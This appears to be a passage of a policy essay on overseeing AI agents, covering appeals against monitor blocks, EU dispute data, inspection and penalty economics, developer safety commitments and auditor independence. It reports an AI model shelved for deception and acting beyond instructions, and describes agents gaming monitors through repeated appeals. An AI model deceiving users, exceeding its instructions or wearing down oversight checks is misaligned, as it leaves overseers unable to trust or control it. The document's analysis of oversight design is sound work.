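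Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds that deadlines should be short and public, reviewers should have a guaranteed right to the records they need, and a reviewer's silence should not count as a refusal. For example, the shop could release the email if nobody reviews it within an hour. That rule would be bad for deleting a database, where a missed deadline should send the case to someone more senior.

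Some feedback doesn't need a full appeal. TSPA describes "disagreement reports", which let users mark a decision as wrong without asking anyone to reopen it. For example, a clerk who has already phoned a customer may no longer care about a blocked email, but her report could still help the shop find a bad rule.

### When the review has to come first

US courts decide whether a person is entitled to a hearing before the government acts against her by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case of 1976. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after examining his file, and he argued that the Constitution gave him a right to a hearing first. The Court held that a hearing afterwards, with back payment if he won, was enough. It weighed three factors:

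1. The private interest at stake, including how long a wrong decision would last.
2. The risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of the additional safeguard.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, six years earlier, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing else to live on.

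The test doesn't bind private companies, but an operator or a regulator could borrow it. The third factor would then have to include the people whom a block protects. The Court did not turn the test into arithmetic, but a simple version for monitoring would be to review a block before it takes effect if:

Δe × L > B + R

Here Δe is how much the review would reduce the chance of a wrong decision, L is the loss a wrong decision would cause before a later appeal could undo it, B is the cost of the review, and R is the harm expected during the review.

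Wrongly suspending all the shop's agents would cost $50,000. Suppose a review beforehand would lower the chance of error from 20% to 5%, saving an expected $7,500 (0.15 × $50,000). If the review costs $500 and the agents would do $1,000 of harm in the meantime, the overseer should hold the review first. If the agents are leaking card numbers and would do $100,000 of harm during the review, the overseer should suspend them at once and hold the review within hours.

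A single held email is different because L is small. If the manager can release it within ten minutes, the shop loses almost nothing, so the gate can block first and the clerk can object afterward. This works only if the appeal is fast. If the manager took three days, L might include a lost customer. The Court accepted a later hearing for Eldridge even though claimants typically waited more than a year, which is one of the less convincing parts of its decision.

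The same reasoning applies to what an agent does to other people. An agent should generally have to wait for a review before permanently deleting someone's account, but not before hiding a suspicious post for an hour.

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected soon after the decision that the test weighs errors and costs but neglects people's dignity. His objection fits the evidence that people value a chance to speak regardless of the result. An operator might therefore hear a clerk out even where the test would not require it.

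### A proposal to fix the terms of an appeal in advance

*Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions* (Pinto, 2026) proposes a technical format for appeals against AI agents' actions. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. One independent researcher wrote it, and it has no official standing. The draft is dated 29 August 2026 and expires on 2 March 2027.

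In Pinto's main example, a platform gives an agent valid permission to suspend Alice's account. The agent suspends it, and the software issues a signed receipt. These records may prove that the platform followed its own procedure. But Alice can't necessarily tell from them where to challenge the suspension, how long she has, or who chose the body that will hear her. She also can't tell whether the platform switched to a friendlier body after suspending her.

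Under the proposal, the platform would write down the terms of a challenge before the agent acts. The permission would then include a digest of those terms, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The terms would cover:

- the forum that hears challenges, and the address for filing them
- who may file, and under what procedure
- how long they have, which in Pinto's sample is 30 days from proven delivery of the notice
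- whether a filing pauses the action
- who chose the forum, with their signatures

The forum signs a confirmation that it accepts this kind of case. Those who selected the forum then sign the terms, the platform signs the whole file, and the permission includes the file's digest. The software that carries out the suspension can check the signatures and the digest before it acts. If the platform later swaps the forum or shortens the deadline, the file will no longer match the digest in the permission.

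A program that verifies these records reports whether the forum was chosen by the platform alone, by several parties or by an outsider, or that it can't determine this. It never reports that the forum is independent. A signature proves only that someone held a particular key, and one company could hold the keys of the platform, the forum and the supposed outsider. Independence also depends on who pays the forum's staff and who can dismiss them. The program is right not to report independence, since a green tick labelled "independent" would mislead people like Alice.

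Pinto also covers a case that designers could easily overlook. If Alice can read the terms only by logging in to her account, the suspension takes away her means of contesting it. The format therefore requires anyone who claims that affected people have access to provide another way to reach the terms.

A platform can decide that a filing has no effect, holds an action that has not happened yet, or "fences" an action that has happened but is not yet final. With a fence, the platform could keep Alice's account suspended but could not erase her photos. A hold helps only people who know about the action beforehand, and third parties often don't. Neither a hold nor a fence is a remedy, as Pinto stresses, because pausing a suspension doesn't repay the income Alice lost.

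The proposal has had little testing. Pinto reports working versions in three programming languages, one of them written with AI assistance from the specification alone, but he controlled the specification, the tests and the judging. This suggests the format is precise enough to implement, but doesn't show that platforms would adopt it. They have little reason to unless a law or a large customer requires it.

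### Appeals on Discord

There is little evidence on appeals against AI agents' actions, so the best available evidence comes from content moderation. For *Mapping Community Appeals Systems*, Lee, Doan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 volunteers who each moderated a Discord server (a chat community) with more than 1,000 members.

These volunteers had built most of an appeals process themselves. A bot sends banned members the reason for the ban and instructions for appealing. Other bots save the offending message, the surrounding conversation and the member's history for reviewers. Moderators usually decide appeals as a group, and some servers exclude whoever imposed the ban because, as one moderator said, moderators "don't like going back on their decisions".

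But Discord appeals mainly serve to rehabilitate people who did break the rules. Nearly every appeal form asked members why they had been penalised and why the moderators should accept the appeal. Appeals usually failed if the member refused to show regret. Some servers rejected any appeal made within a set period, such as two weeks, on the theory that people who appeal quickly are still angry. These practices work badly for members who did nothing wrong, since they have nothing to regret and good reason to appeal at once. One moderator opposed a strict waiting period because staff sometimes ban people in retaliation.

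The shop should therefore copy the practices of storing the context and excluding the original decider from the appeal, but its form should ask the clerk what the gate got wrong. The study also doesn't show whether members found the process fair, because Lee and colleagues spoke only to moderators.

### Appeals under EU law

The Digital Services Act has produced far more data. Article 20 requires platforms to run an internal appeals system, and Article 21 lets users take disputes to a certified outside body. These bodies are free or nearly free for users, but their decisions do not bind the platforms, which only have to engage with the process in good faith.

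The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives the totals for internal appeals. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of the outside dispute settlement bodies. Some of them work for User Rights, one of the bodies they discuss, and the others work for a company that sells moderation software.

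| Appeals | Share decided against the platform |
|---|---|
| Internal appeals, 165 million in two years | 30% |
| Outside bodies, closed cases, first half of 2025 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, about 2,900 decisions after reviewing the content | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all of its roughly 10,300 decisions | 88% |
| User Rights, concluded proceedings in 2025 | 84% |

The two highest figures are weak evidence of how often platforms were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe can rule for the user by default when a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, and 72% of its decisions were defaults. User Rights based its decision on missing information in 66% of the cases in which a platform had restricted content and should have supplied it.

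Missing evidence was worst in disputes about suspended accounts, the closest parallel to suspending an operator's agents. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, and it reversed the platform's decision in 35% of those. It reports that platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. In The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* (2025), a YouTube spokesperson replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data.

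Winning by default may achieve little, because platforms don't have to obey the ruling. According to Eder and colleagues, the final outcome matched User Rights' ruling in about 90% of cases at TikTok but about 13% at Meta. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) describes more than 1,000 disputes over potentially harmful posts, brought by three organisations. Appeals Centre Europe, which Hughes runs, disagreed with the platforms in 68% of those it reviewed, but the posts stayed online in the vast majority of cases.

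An appeals body for AI agents would face the same difficulty, because the operator holds the trace. A law could give the reviewer direct access to the trace and make a default ruling binding until the operator produces the trace, so that the operator would lose something by withholding evidence.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviews a small number of moderation decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and its rulings on individual cases bind the company. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), an article by one of the Board's founding members, describes how Meta removed a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, then restored it after the Board overruled the removal.

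The Board's broader recommendations do not bind Meta, although a Board committee tracks and publishes the company's responses. Meta chose many of the first members, but the Board now recruits its own. Meta is also the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board. The founding member maintains that this hasn't compromised the Board's independence but would prefer a fund supported by the whole industry. Abiri is more sceptical, and cites research as evidence that the Board's dependence on Meta limits its independence, its access to data and its ability to get decisions carried out.

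The Board has binding power over very few cases, while the EU bodies have advisory power over thousands. A few binding cases can still be useful if the reviewer chooses them well. TSPA notes that the Board has several times taken up decisions that Meta had already corrected, to find out what had gone wrong in the process. For AI agents, it might work best to combine quick, cheap reviews of ordinary blocks with a body that has binding powers over cases that expose a faulty rule.

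### What appeals reveal about a monitor's errors

Every successful appeal is an example of a mistake by the monitor, but the share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of how often the monitor is wrong. Suppose a monitor blocks 10,000 actions. Operators appeal 400 of the blocks, and reviewers reverse 240. The success rate is 60%, but it leaves out the 9,600 blocks that nobody appealed.

- 240 of 400 is 60%, which would be the error rate if the other blocks were just like the ones that people appealed against.
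- 240 of 10,000 is 2.4%, which would be the error rate if every other block were correct.

To find out, the monitor's owner has to check a random sample of the 9,600 blocks that nobody appealed against. If 15% of the sample are wrong, the estimate is:

(240 + 0.15 × 9,600) ÷ 10,000 = 1,680 ÷ 10,000 = 16.8%

This assumes that the reviewers decided the appeals correctly. With a sample of 300 blocks, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 13% to 21%, which excludes both simple answers. The appeals found only 240 of about 1,680 wrong blocks, or one in seven.

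The same problem came up in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The two sides cited reversal rates for officials' decisions ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted, and the Court concluded that such statistics rarely measure fairness well.

People who appeal are not typical. TSPA explains that they usually believe the decision was a mistake and care enough to spend time on it, while deliberate rule-breakers seldom bother. This raises the success rate of appeals. Others don't appeal because they never saw the notice or don't expect anyone to listen. If large companies appeal every decision and small shops appeal none, adjusting the monitor based on appeals will gradually make it favor the large companies.

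Operators also have a reason to appeal when the monitor blocks a good action, but not when it allows a bad one. If the monitor's maker learned only from these appeals, each correction would make the monitor more lenient. Random checks can't easily correct this, because misses are so rare. The monitor in the earlier example missed 10 harmful actions among the roughly 995,000 it allowed, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one. Complaints from affected third parties are a much better way to find misses, so there is a practical as well as a moral reason to give those people a right of appeal.

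Sorting reversals by rule makes them more useful. If 150 of the 240 involve refunds that managers approved by phone, the shop should start recording those approvals in the order system, where the gate can read them. It can then run the changed rule in log-only mode before relying on it.

### Delay, floods of appeals and reviews that change nothing

Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case. That wait may be tolerable for an appeal about an old photograph, but not for one about an email about a lamp. Appeals can be decided faster if the easy cases never reach a formal review. At User Rights, platforms corrected their own decisions in 35.8% of completed cases after seeing the user's explanation. The shop could do the same by showing the clerk's reason to her manager before anyone opens a case.

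When appealing is easy, more people appeal, including people with no chance of success. Platforms have traditionally limited appeals by requiring longer forms, but a language model can complete a long form in seconds. The Discord moderators treated length as a sign of sincerity and were confident that they could recognise appeals written by AI, though nobody tested whether they could. AI is also leading more people to complain. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* (2026) reports that complaints rose from 2,264 to 3,490, partly because AI tools suggest the Ombudsman to people who ask for help with the EU's administration. Many of those people may have good complaints, and the figures don't show that AI systems filed any themselves.

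An operator could, however, set its agent to appeal every block. At ten minutes each, 400 appeals would take reviewers 67 hours, and 10,000 would take 1,667 hours. Unlimited repeat appeals would be worse. If reviewers wrongly approve a harmful action 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, an agent that appeals ten times has a 40% chance of getting the action approved. An operator should therefore get one appeal per block unless it has new evidence.

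A refundable deposit could deter hopeless appeals without discouraging good ones. Let q be the chance that an appeal succeeds, V its value to the appellant, and D the deposit, which the appellant loses if the appeal fails. Appealing pays if:

qV > (1 − q)D

If an agent has a 60% chance of winning an appeal over a blocked email worth $50, appealing is worthwhile with any deposit below $75. If the chance is 2%, the deposit must be below about $1. A $5 deposit would therefore stop an agent from automatically appealing blocks that are almost certainly right. Affected third parties should not have to pay the deposit, because they did not choose to deal with the agent and may have little money. Pinto adds that any such limits should be fixed before the agent acts, and warns that if each filing automatically pauses an action, cheap filings could delay expensive or urgent work.

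Finally, an appeals process can be fast and orderly and still change nothing. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or its use. Institutions often denied responsibility, restricted challenges, or made small concessions that gained them time. The cases show that people who win a concession may have to fight again to get it carried out. They don't show how often institutions respond in these ways, because the researchers chose well-documented disputes.

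A low reversal rate could mean that the monitor is accurate or that the appeals process is a formality. An overseer could test the process by planting some blocks it knows are wrong, having people appeal them in the ordinary way, and counting how many the reviewers reverse. It should then check how many of the reversals took effect and whether the monitor repeats the same mistakes a month later.

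## When the threat of a penalty is believed

An overseer that finds the shop's gate switched off, or its appeals process a formality, has to respond, and most threaten a fine. The threat is credible if the overseer would carry it out. The shop's manager has to guess whether it would, and she may well guess that a small office won't spend a year in court to bankrupt a lamp shop.

### The deterrence condition

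Suppose an operator saves $10,000 a year by leaving its gate in log-only mode. Call this gain G. The overseer inspects a share i of operators each year, an inspection detects a violation with probability d, and the penalty is F. Breaking the rule costs the operator i × d × F on average, so the threat is large enough if:

i × d × F ≥ G

Suppose the penalty is $500,000 and inspections detect 40% of violations, perhaps because some operators switch the gate back on before a visit. The overseer then has to inspect at least 5% of its cases ($10,000 ÷ (0.4 × $500,000)).

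That is a modest rate, but small changes raise it:

- The shop's total assets are $200,000, so a fine of $500,000 frightens it no more than a fine of $200,000. The overseer would have to inspect 12.5% of operators like the shop.
- If the overseer imposes the penalty in only half the cases where it could, the rate rises to 10%.
- If inspectors also wrongly penalise 10% of the compliant operators they visit, obeying the rule is no longer safe. Breaking it raises the chance of a penalty at each inspection by 30 percentage points instead of 40, and the rate rises to 6.7%.

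The White House accord sets no penalty, so more inspections would increase only the risk of embarrassment. The detection rate can also be lower than it looks if inspectors would rather not find violations, which may depend on who pays them.

Operators respond to the inspection rates and fines they believe they face. An overseer that inspects 5% of operators and never mentions it may deter fewer of them than one that inspects 3% and publishes every fine.

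### Why a larger penalty may not reduce violations

The condition treats the inspection rate as fixed, but overseers also react to what operators do. Inspections cost money, and an overseer that keeps finding nothing will probably move its staff to other work. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game.

In a simple version, each inspection costs the overseer c, and catching a violation is worth B to it, for instance because of the harm that it prevents. If a share v of operators break the rule, an inspection is worth v × d × B on average. The overseer inspects more when this is above c and less when it is below. Operators break the rule more when i × d × F is below G and less when it is above. Neither side has a reason to change when:

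v = c ÷ (d × B)

i = G ÷ (d × F)

The penalty F appears only in the formula for inspections. With an inspection cost of $2,000 and a value of $50,000 for each violation caught, the results are:

| Change | Operators inspected | Operators breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% |
| Penalty doubles to $1,000,000 | 2.5% | 10% |
| Inspections cost half as much | 5% | 5% |
| Inspections detect 80% of violations | 2.5% | 5% |

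When the penalty doubles, operators at first have good reason to comply. Inspections then find almost no violations, so the overseer cuts back on them, and some operators notice and go back to breaking the rule. The overseer spends less on inspections, but the harm stays the same.

This result depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail. The first is that the overseer can't commit to an inspection rate. If a law made it inspect a random 5% of operators every year regardless of earlier findings, doubling the penalty would raise the expected cost of a violation to $20,000, twice the gain, and operators would have reason to comply.

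The second assumption is that the overseer doesn't benefit from the fine. If it kept the money, catching a violation would be worth $550,000 to it instead of $50,000, and the violation rate would settle at about 0.9%. But it would then profit from reporting violations that had not happened.

The overseer must also be able to afford as many inspections as it wants. Suppose its budget lets it inspect only 3% of operators. A violation then costs an operator $6,000 in penalties on average, less than the $10,000 gain, so every operator has reason to break the rule. Doubling the penalty raises the average cost to $12,000, and the violation rate falls from 100% to 10%. A new regulator of AI agents is more likely to have too few inspectors than too many, so larger penalties could help it at first.

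After that, cheaper and better inspections reduce violations more. AI agents may be easier to inspect than restaurants or factories, because an overseer can rerun a gate's decisions from its traces without a site visit. If that cut the cost of an inspection from $2,000 to $200, the violation rate in the example would fall to 1%. The rerun is reliable only if the operator can't edit the traces first.

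### Penalties too large to use

Larger fines are a tempting substitute for inspectors because legislators can write them into law without spending money, but overseers may be unwilling to impose severe penalties. Suspending a major developer's models, for example, also stops the agents of every business that relies on them. A court may reduce a fine it considers out of proportion, and an inspector who thinks the fine for a missing log file is absurd may leave the violation out of her report.

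If s is the probability that the overseer imposes a penalty after finding a violation, the operator faces an expected penalty of i × d × s × F. A $50,000 fine that the overseer imposes 90% of the time costs a detected violator $45,000 on average, while a $500,000 fine that it imposes 5% of the time costs $25,000.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a solution in which an overseer starts with persuasion and becomes harsher only if the violation continues. The later steps are a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally its revocation. They drew the steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. For the shop, the overseer might first visit and allow two weeks to repair the gate, then impose a small fine, and then ban the shop from sending email through agents. When the shop complies, the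 overseer moves back down the pyramid.

The shop finds each step credible because it is only a little worse than the last and the overseer has already tried something gentler. The severe penalty at the top still matters because an operator could otherwise ignore the lower steps. In the Australian nursing-home study, compliance fell under inspectors who were merely tolerant, which fits this reasoning.

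Graduated sanctions barely penalize the first violation. An operator could save $10,000 a year by running without a working gate until its first inspection, then repair the gate. It could also close and reopen under another name to return to the lowest penalty. Graduated sanctions therefore suit repeated, repairable failures, such as poor record-keeping. If an agent can delete a hospital's records, the first violation may do all the harm, so the overseer needs a gate or a heavy penalty from the start.

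### Narrowing what an agent may do

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would apply graduated sanctions to AI agents through the organisations they deal with. Operators would register each agent to an identified person or company. The agent would carry a signed credential stating what it may do, and software on each side of a transaction would check the action against the parties' contract.

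Under one part of the proposal, an agent that sees another agent break a rule reports it. After someone verifies the breach, each organisation that deals with the offending agent narrows that agent's "standing" in proportion to the breach, then restores it once the operator has put things right. If the shop's agent had sent customers false refund promises, the mail service might accept only those of its emails that an employee had approved. Once the shop had repaired its gate and compensated the customers, the agent could send email freely again.

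Blycha and colleagues take the idea from Colin Turnbull's account of the BaMbuti, a people of the Ituri forest in central Africa who had no chiefs or courts. A hunter named Cephu secretly set his net in front of everyone else's. The others took back the meat and ignored him for hours, and a youth refused him a chair. Later that night he joined their singing and was one of the group again. Blycha and colleagues note that critics accuse Turnbull of idealising the BaMbuti, and they use the story only for the structure of the sanction.

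For an agent, this kind of sanction could be more credible than a fine because the parties write it into software beforehand, so it doesn't depend on anyone's resolve to punish a breach later. It is also less drastic than revoking the agent's credential, which AULA also allows. Revocation disables every sub-agent whose authority came from that credential, and Blycha and colleagues recommend narrowing the agent's authority instead where a full stop would cause serious losses. Contracts could also give an operator a set period to repair a breach.

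The penalty limits how much business the operator can do, so it would work even if the agent is indifferent to its own standing. But the mail service also loses business when it restricts the shop, so it may agree to weaker terms to keep a good customer. A competitor could file false reports. An unregistered agent has no standing to lose, although organisations that admit only registered agents would turn it away.

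Nobody has tested whether the proposal works. Blycha and colleagues suggest simulating the sanction and measuring, among other things, false and collusive reports. They say that which combination of controls works best is an open empirical question. They also invite governments and companies that want to build such systems to hold commercial discussions with them, so they have an interest in the proposal's adoption.

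### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a legal duty can carry very little threat of a penalty. Since July 2023, it has applied to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before they use it, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial or ethnic group. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.6.

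*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law doesn't require an employer to act on a low ratio. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, or 4.6%. Some of the other 373 may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. An outsider can't tell these employers from violators, a problem that gives the paper its title. In the deterrence condition, the chance of detection is close to zero when the only evidence of a violation is a missing document that the employer may not have needed.

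The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, did little better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its work. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the agency had missed, while the agency had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews.

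If all 17 were real violations, the agency's detection rate was about 6%. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). At that rate of detection, even if the city inspected every employer every year, a first violation would cost an employer about $30 on average, which is surely less than the price of an audit. Penalties rise for further violations, so an employer that persisted could owe much more, but only after the agency had noticed it.

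A Comptroller newsletter reposted by 100percentbronx (2025) adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI. Applicants often didn't know either, so they had no reason to complain. The same is true of a customer who never learns that an AI agent wrote to her.

The evidence doesn't show how many employers would have complied under a larger fine or more competent inspections, because the city tried neither. It also concerns a duty to publish documents, whereas an overseer that could read a gate's settings directly would depend less on what operators chose to disclose.

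### More inspections with little effect

A randomised trial on factory pollution in India suggests that more inspections may not be enough to solve New York's problem. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with a state environmental regulator that doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The regulator normally chose which plants to inspect, but it had to assign the extra inspections at random. The plants in the group with extra inspections increased their compliance only slightly.

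In an earlier version of their study, Duflo and colleagues report that plants in the group with extra visits were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, and it mostly reserved costly penalties for them. In their 2014 working paper, Duflo and colleagues estimate that an average inspection cost a plant in the group with extra visits about half as much as it cost a plant elsewhere.

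The deterrence condition explains why this could happen. A plant that was somewhat over the limit faced a real penalty close to zero, so doubling the inspection rate barely raised the penalty it could expect. A regulator of AI agents could make the same mistake if it inspected twice as many operators but sent most of them only a letter.

When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten inspections a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. The estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the trial's data, so it is less direct evidence than the small effect of the extra inspections.

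An overseer of AI agents should therefore probably send most of its inspectors to operators with broad permissions, earlier violations or credible complaints against them. It would know less than the Indian regulator, which had visited the plants before and knew which industries pollute. Even that regulator had poor information on pollution, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A small share of inspections should stay random, because an overseer that inspects only the operators it already suspects learns nothing about the others, who soon realize that they won't be inspected.

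### Promises that companies make about themselves

Developers sometimes promise to restrain themselves, for example by pausing work on a dangerous model. The company then monitors itself and has to carry out the threat against itself. Outsiders can expect it to pause out of self-interest only if it would lose at least as much by breaking its word, through lost customers, staff and trust, as it would by pausing. If a pause would cost $5 billion and a broken promise $1 billion, the promise depends on the consciences of the company's leaders.

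According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of capability before adequate protections were ready. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that policy with one that separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company will publish safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grade its own progress toward them. It will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

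Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For biological weapons, its models pass most of the quick tests, and slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results after more powerful models were available. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to implement the strictest protections alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive on the futility of unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", which the policy's critics can read as a fourth reason.

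The executive argues that P had become too large. A company that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals, and its pause may not make the world safer if they build the same model a few months later. If every leading company paused together, each would lose much less. This is a good argument for a shared rule that someone else enforces. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, likewise proposes shared safety standards. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, and it made the promise anyway.

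According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. It is reasonable to think Anthropic broke its commitments, since a promise to pause is of little use if the company can withdraw it as the pause becomes likely. But dismissing every company's promises goes too far. Anthropic reports that the old policy pushed it to build stronger filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and nobody knows what it would have built without the policy.

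Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the highest levels, so this also can't show that the company would have refused to pause. The withdrawal does show that a company can drop a unilateral promise without any outside body having a say. California's SB 53 gives such frameworks some legal force, but even if detection were certain, its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is probably far less than a leading developer would gain by releasing a major model on time.

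OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence on the other side. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, having planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). No law or regulator is known to have ordered the decision, so a developer can evidently give up a planned release because of its own tests.

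How much OpenAI sacrificed by cancelling the model is harder to judge. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that observers expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help, so OpenAI gave up something valuable. But it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so it still had plenty of new models to sell. A model that deceives its users and goes beyond their instructions is also a poor product, and a company that cared only about lawsuits and customer complaints might have cancelled it too.

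One cancelled release is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety and profit clearly conflicted. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that failed the company's safety tests while a competitor was about to release something better. To learn from such a case, outsiders would need to know the standard before testing began, and to hear about the models that nearly failed as well as the one that did.

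## When an overseer's findings are believed

OpenAI evaluated GPT-6.1 Astra with its own tests, so outsiders know only what the company chose to disclose about the model's deception. An overseer could check such results, but outsiders would have to decide whether to trust the overseer. On a smaller scale, if an auditor announces that the shop's gate works, the shop's customer has to decide whether to trust the auditor.

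### What a sceptical outsider needs

Before relying on the auditor's finding, the customer would want to know about five things:

- Independence: would the auditor lose anything by reporting that the gate was off?
- Access: did the auditor read the gate's settings and traces, or only the shop's description of them?
- Competence: would the auditor notice that a gate in log-only mode blocks nothing?
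- Freedom to publish: could the shop have kept a bad report from her?
- Power: does anything happen to the shop if the report is bad?

An overseer can have some of these without the others. The shop's own engineer knows the gate better than anyone but could lose his job by criticising it. A university researcher with no ties to the shop may never see a trace. Power has less to do with whether a finding is true, but it supports independence, because an overseer that can demand records doesn't have to stay on good terms with the shop to keep receiving them.

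Strength in one condition can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose outsiders think that one company in five is hiding a serious safety problem (b = 0.2). An overseer finds such a problem with probability d, which depends on its access and competence. Having found it, the overseer reports it clearly with probability h, which depends on its independence and freedom to publish. If it never reports a problem that doesn't exist, the chance that a company with a clean report is still hiding one is:

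b(1 − dh) ÷ (b(1 − dh) + 1 − b)

| Overseer | d | h | Chance of a hidden problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good access, reports everything it finds | 70% | 100% | 7% |
| Good access, reports half of what it finds | 70% | 50% | 14% |
| Narrow access, reports everything it finds | 10% | 100% | 18% |

The findings of the honest overseer with narrow access have hardly changed the original estimate of 20%. A report of a problem is easier to believe than a clean report, because an overseer friendly with a company has little reason to invent a problem.

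### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

The four researchers who ran the trial of extra inspections in the same state also tested a different way of organising these audits. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

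1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plants no longer did.
3. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements, a step known as a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The researchers also ran back-checks under the old system to find out how honest its auditors were. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the emissions limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

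Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants then polluted less. A separate survey at the end of the experiment found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, a modest reduction relative to the variation among plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. This fits the earlier finding that the regulator mostly reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, who therefore had the most to fear from an accurate reading.

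The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or how much central payment would achieve without either. It does show that the same professionals can produce very different reports depending on who hires, pays and checks them.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers also choose their evaluators, so the same conflict of interest arises. Part of the remedy also applies when a second person can measure the answer to a question about an AI agent. For example, a regulator could randomly assign an auditor to the shop. The auditor would plant 100 forbidden refund promises in a test copy of the shop's system, and a second auditor would repeat a fifth of these tests across all shops. If the first auditor reports that the gate stopped 98 promises and the second finds that the same gate stops 60, the regulator has good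 reason to question the first report.

Pollution has an agreed unit and limit, and instruments that two engineers can use in the same way. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Two honest evaluators could study the same model and disagree, and a repeat check could not show which of them was wrong. Paying evaluators for accuracy might even do harm, because they would earn most by predicting what the checker thinks.

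Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors. Gujarat had many firms able to measure smoke, but few organisations can assess an advanced AI model. And the plants in Gujarat already answered to a regulator that could punish them when honest readings showed a violation.

### METR's assessment of four companies

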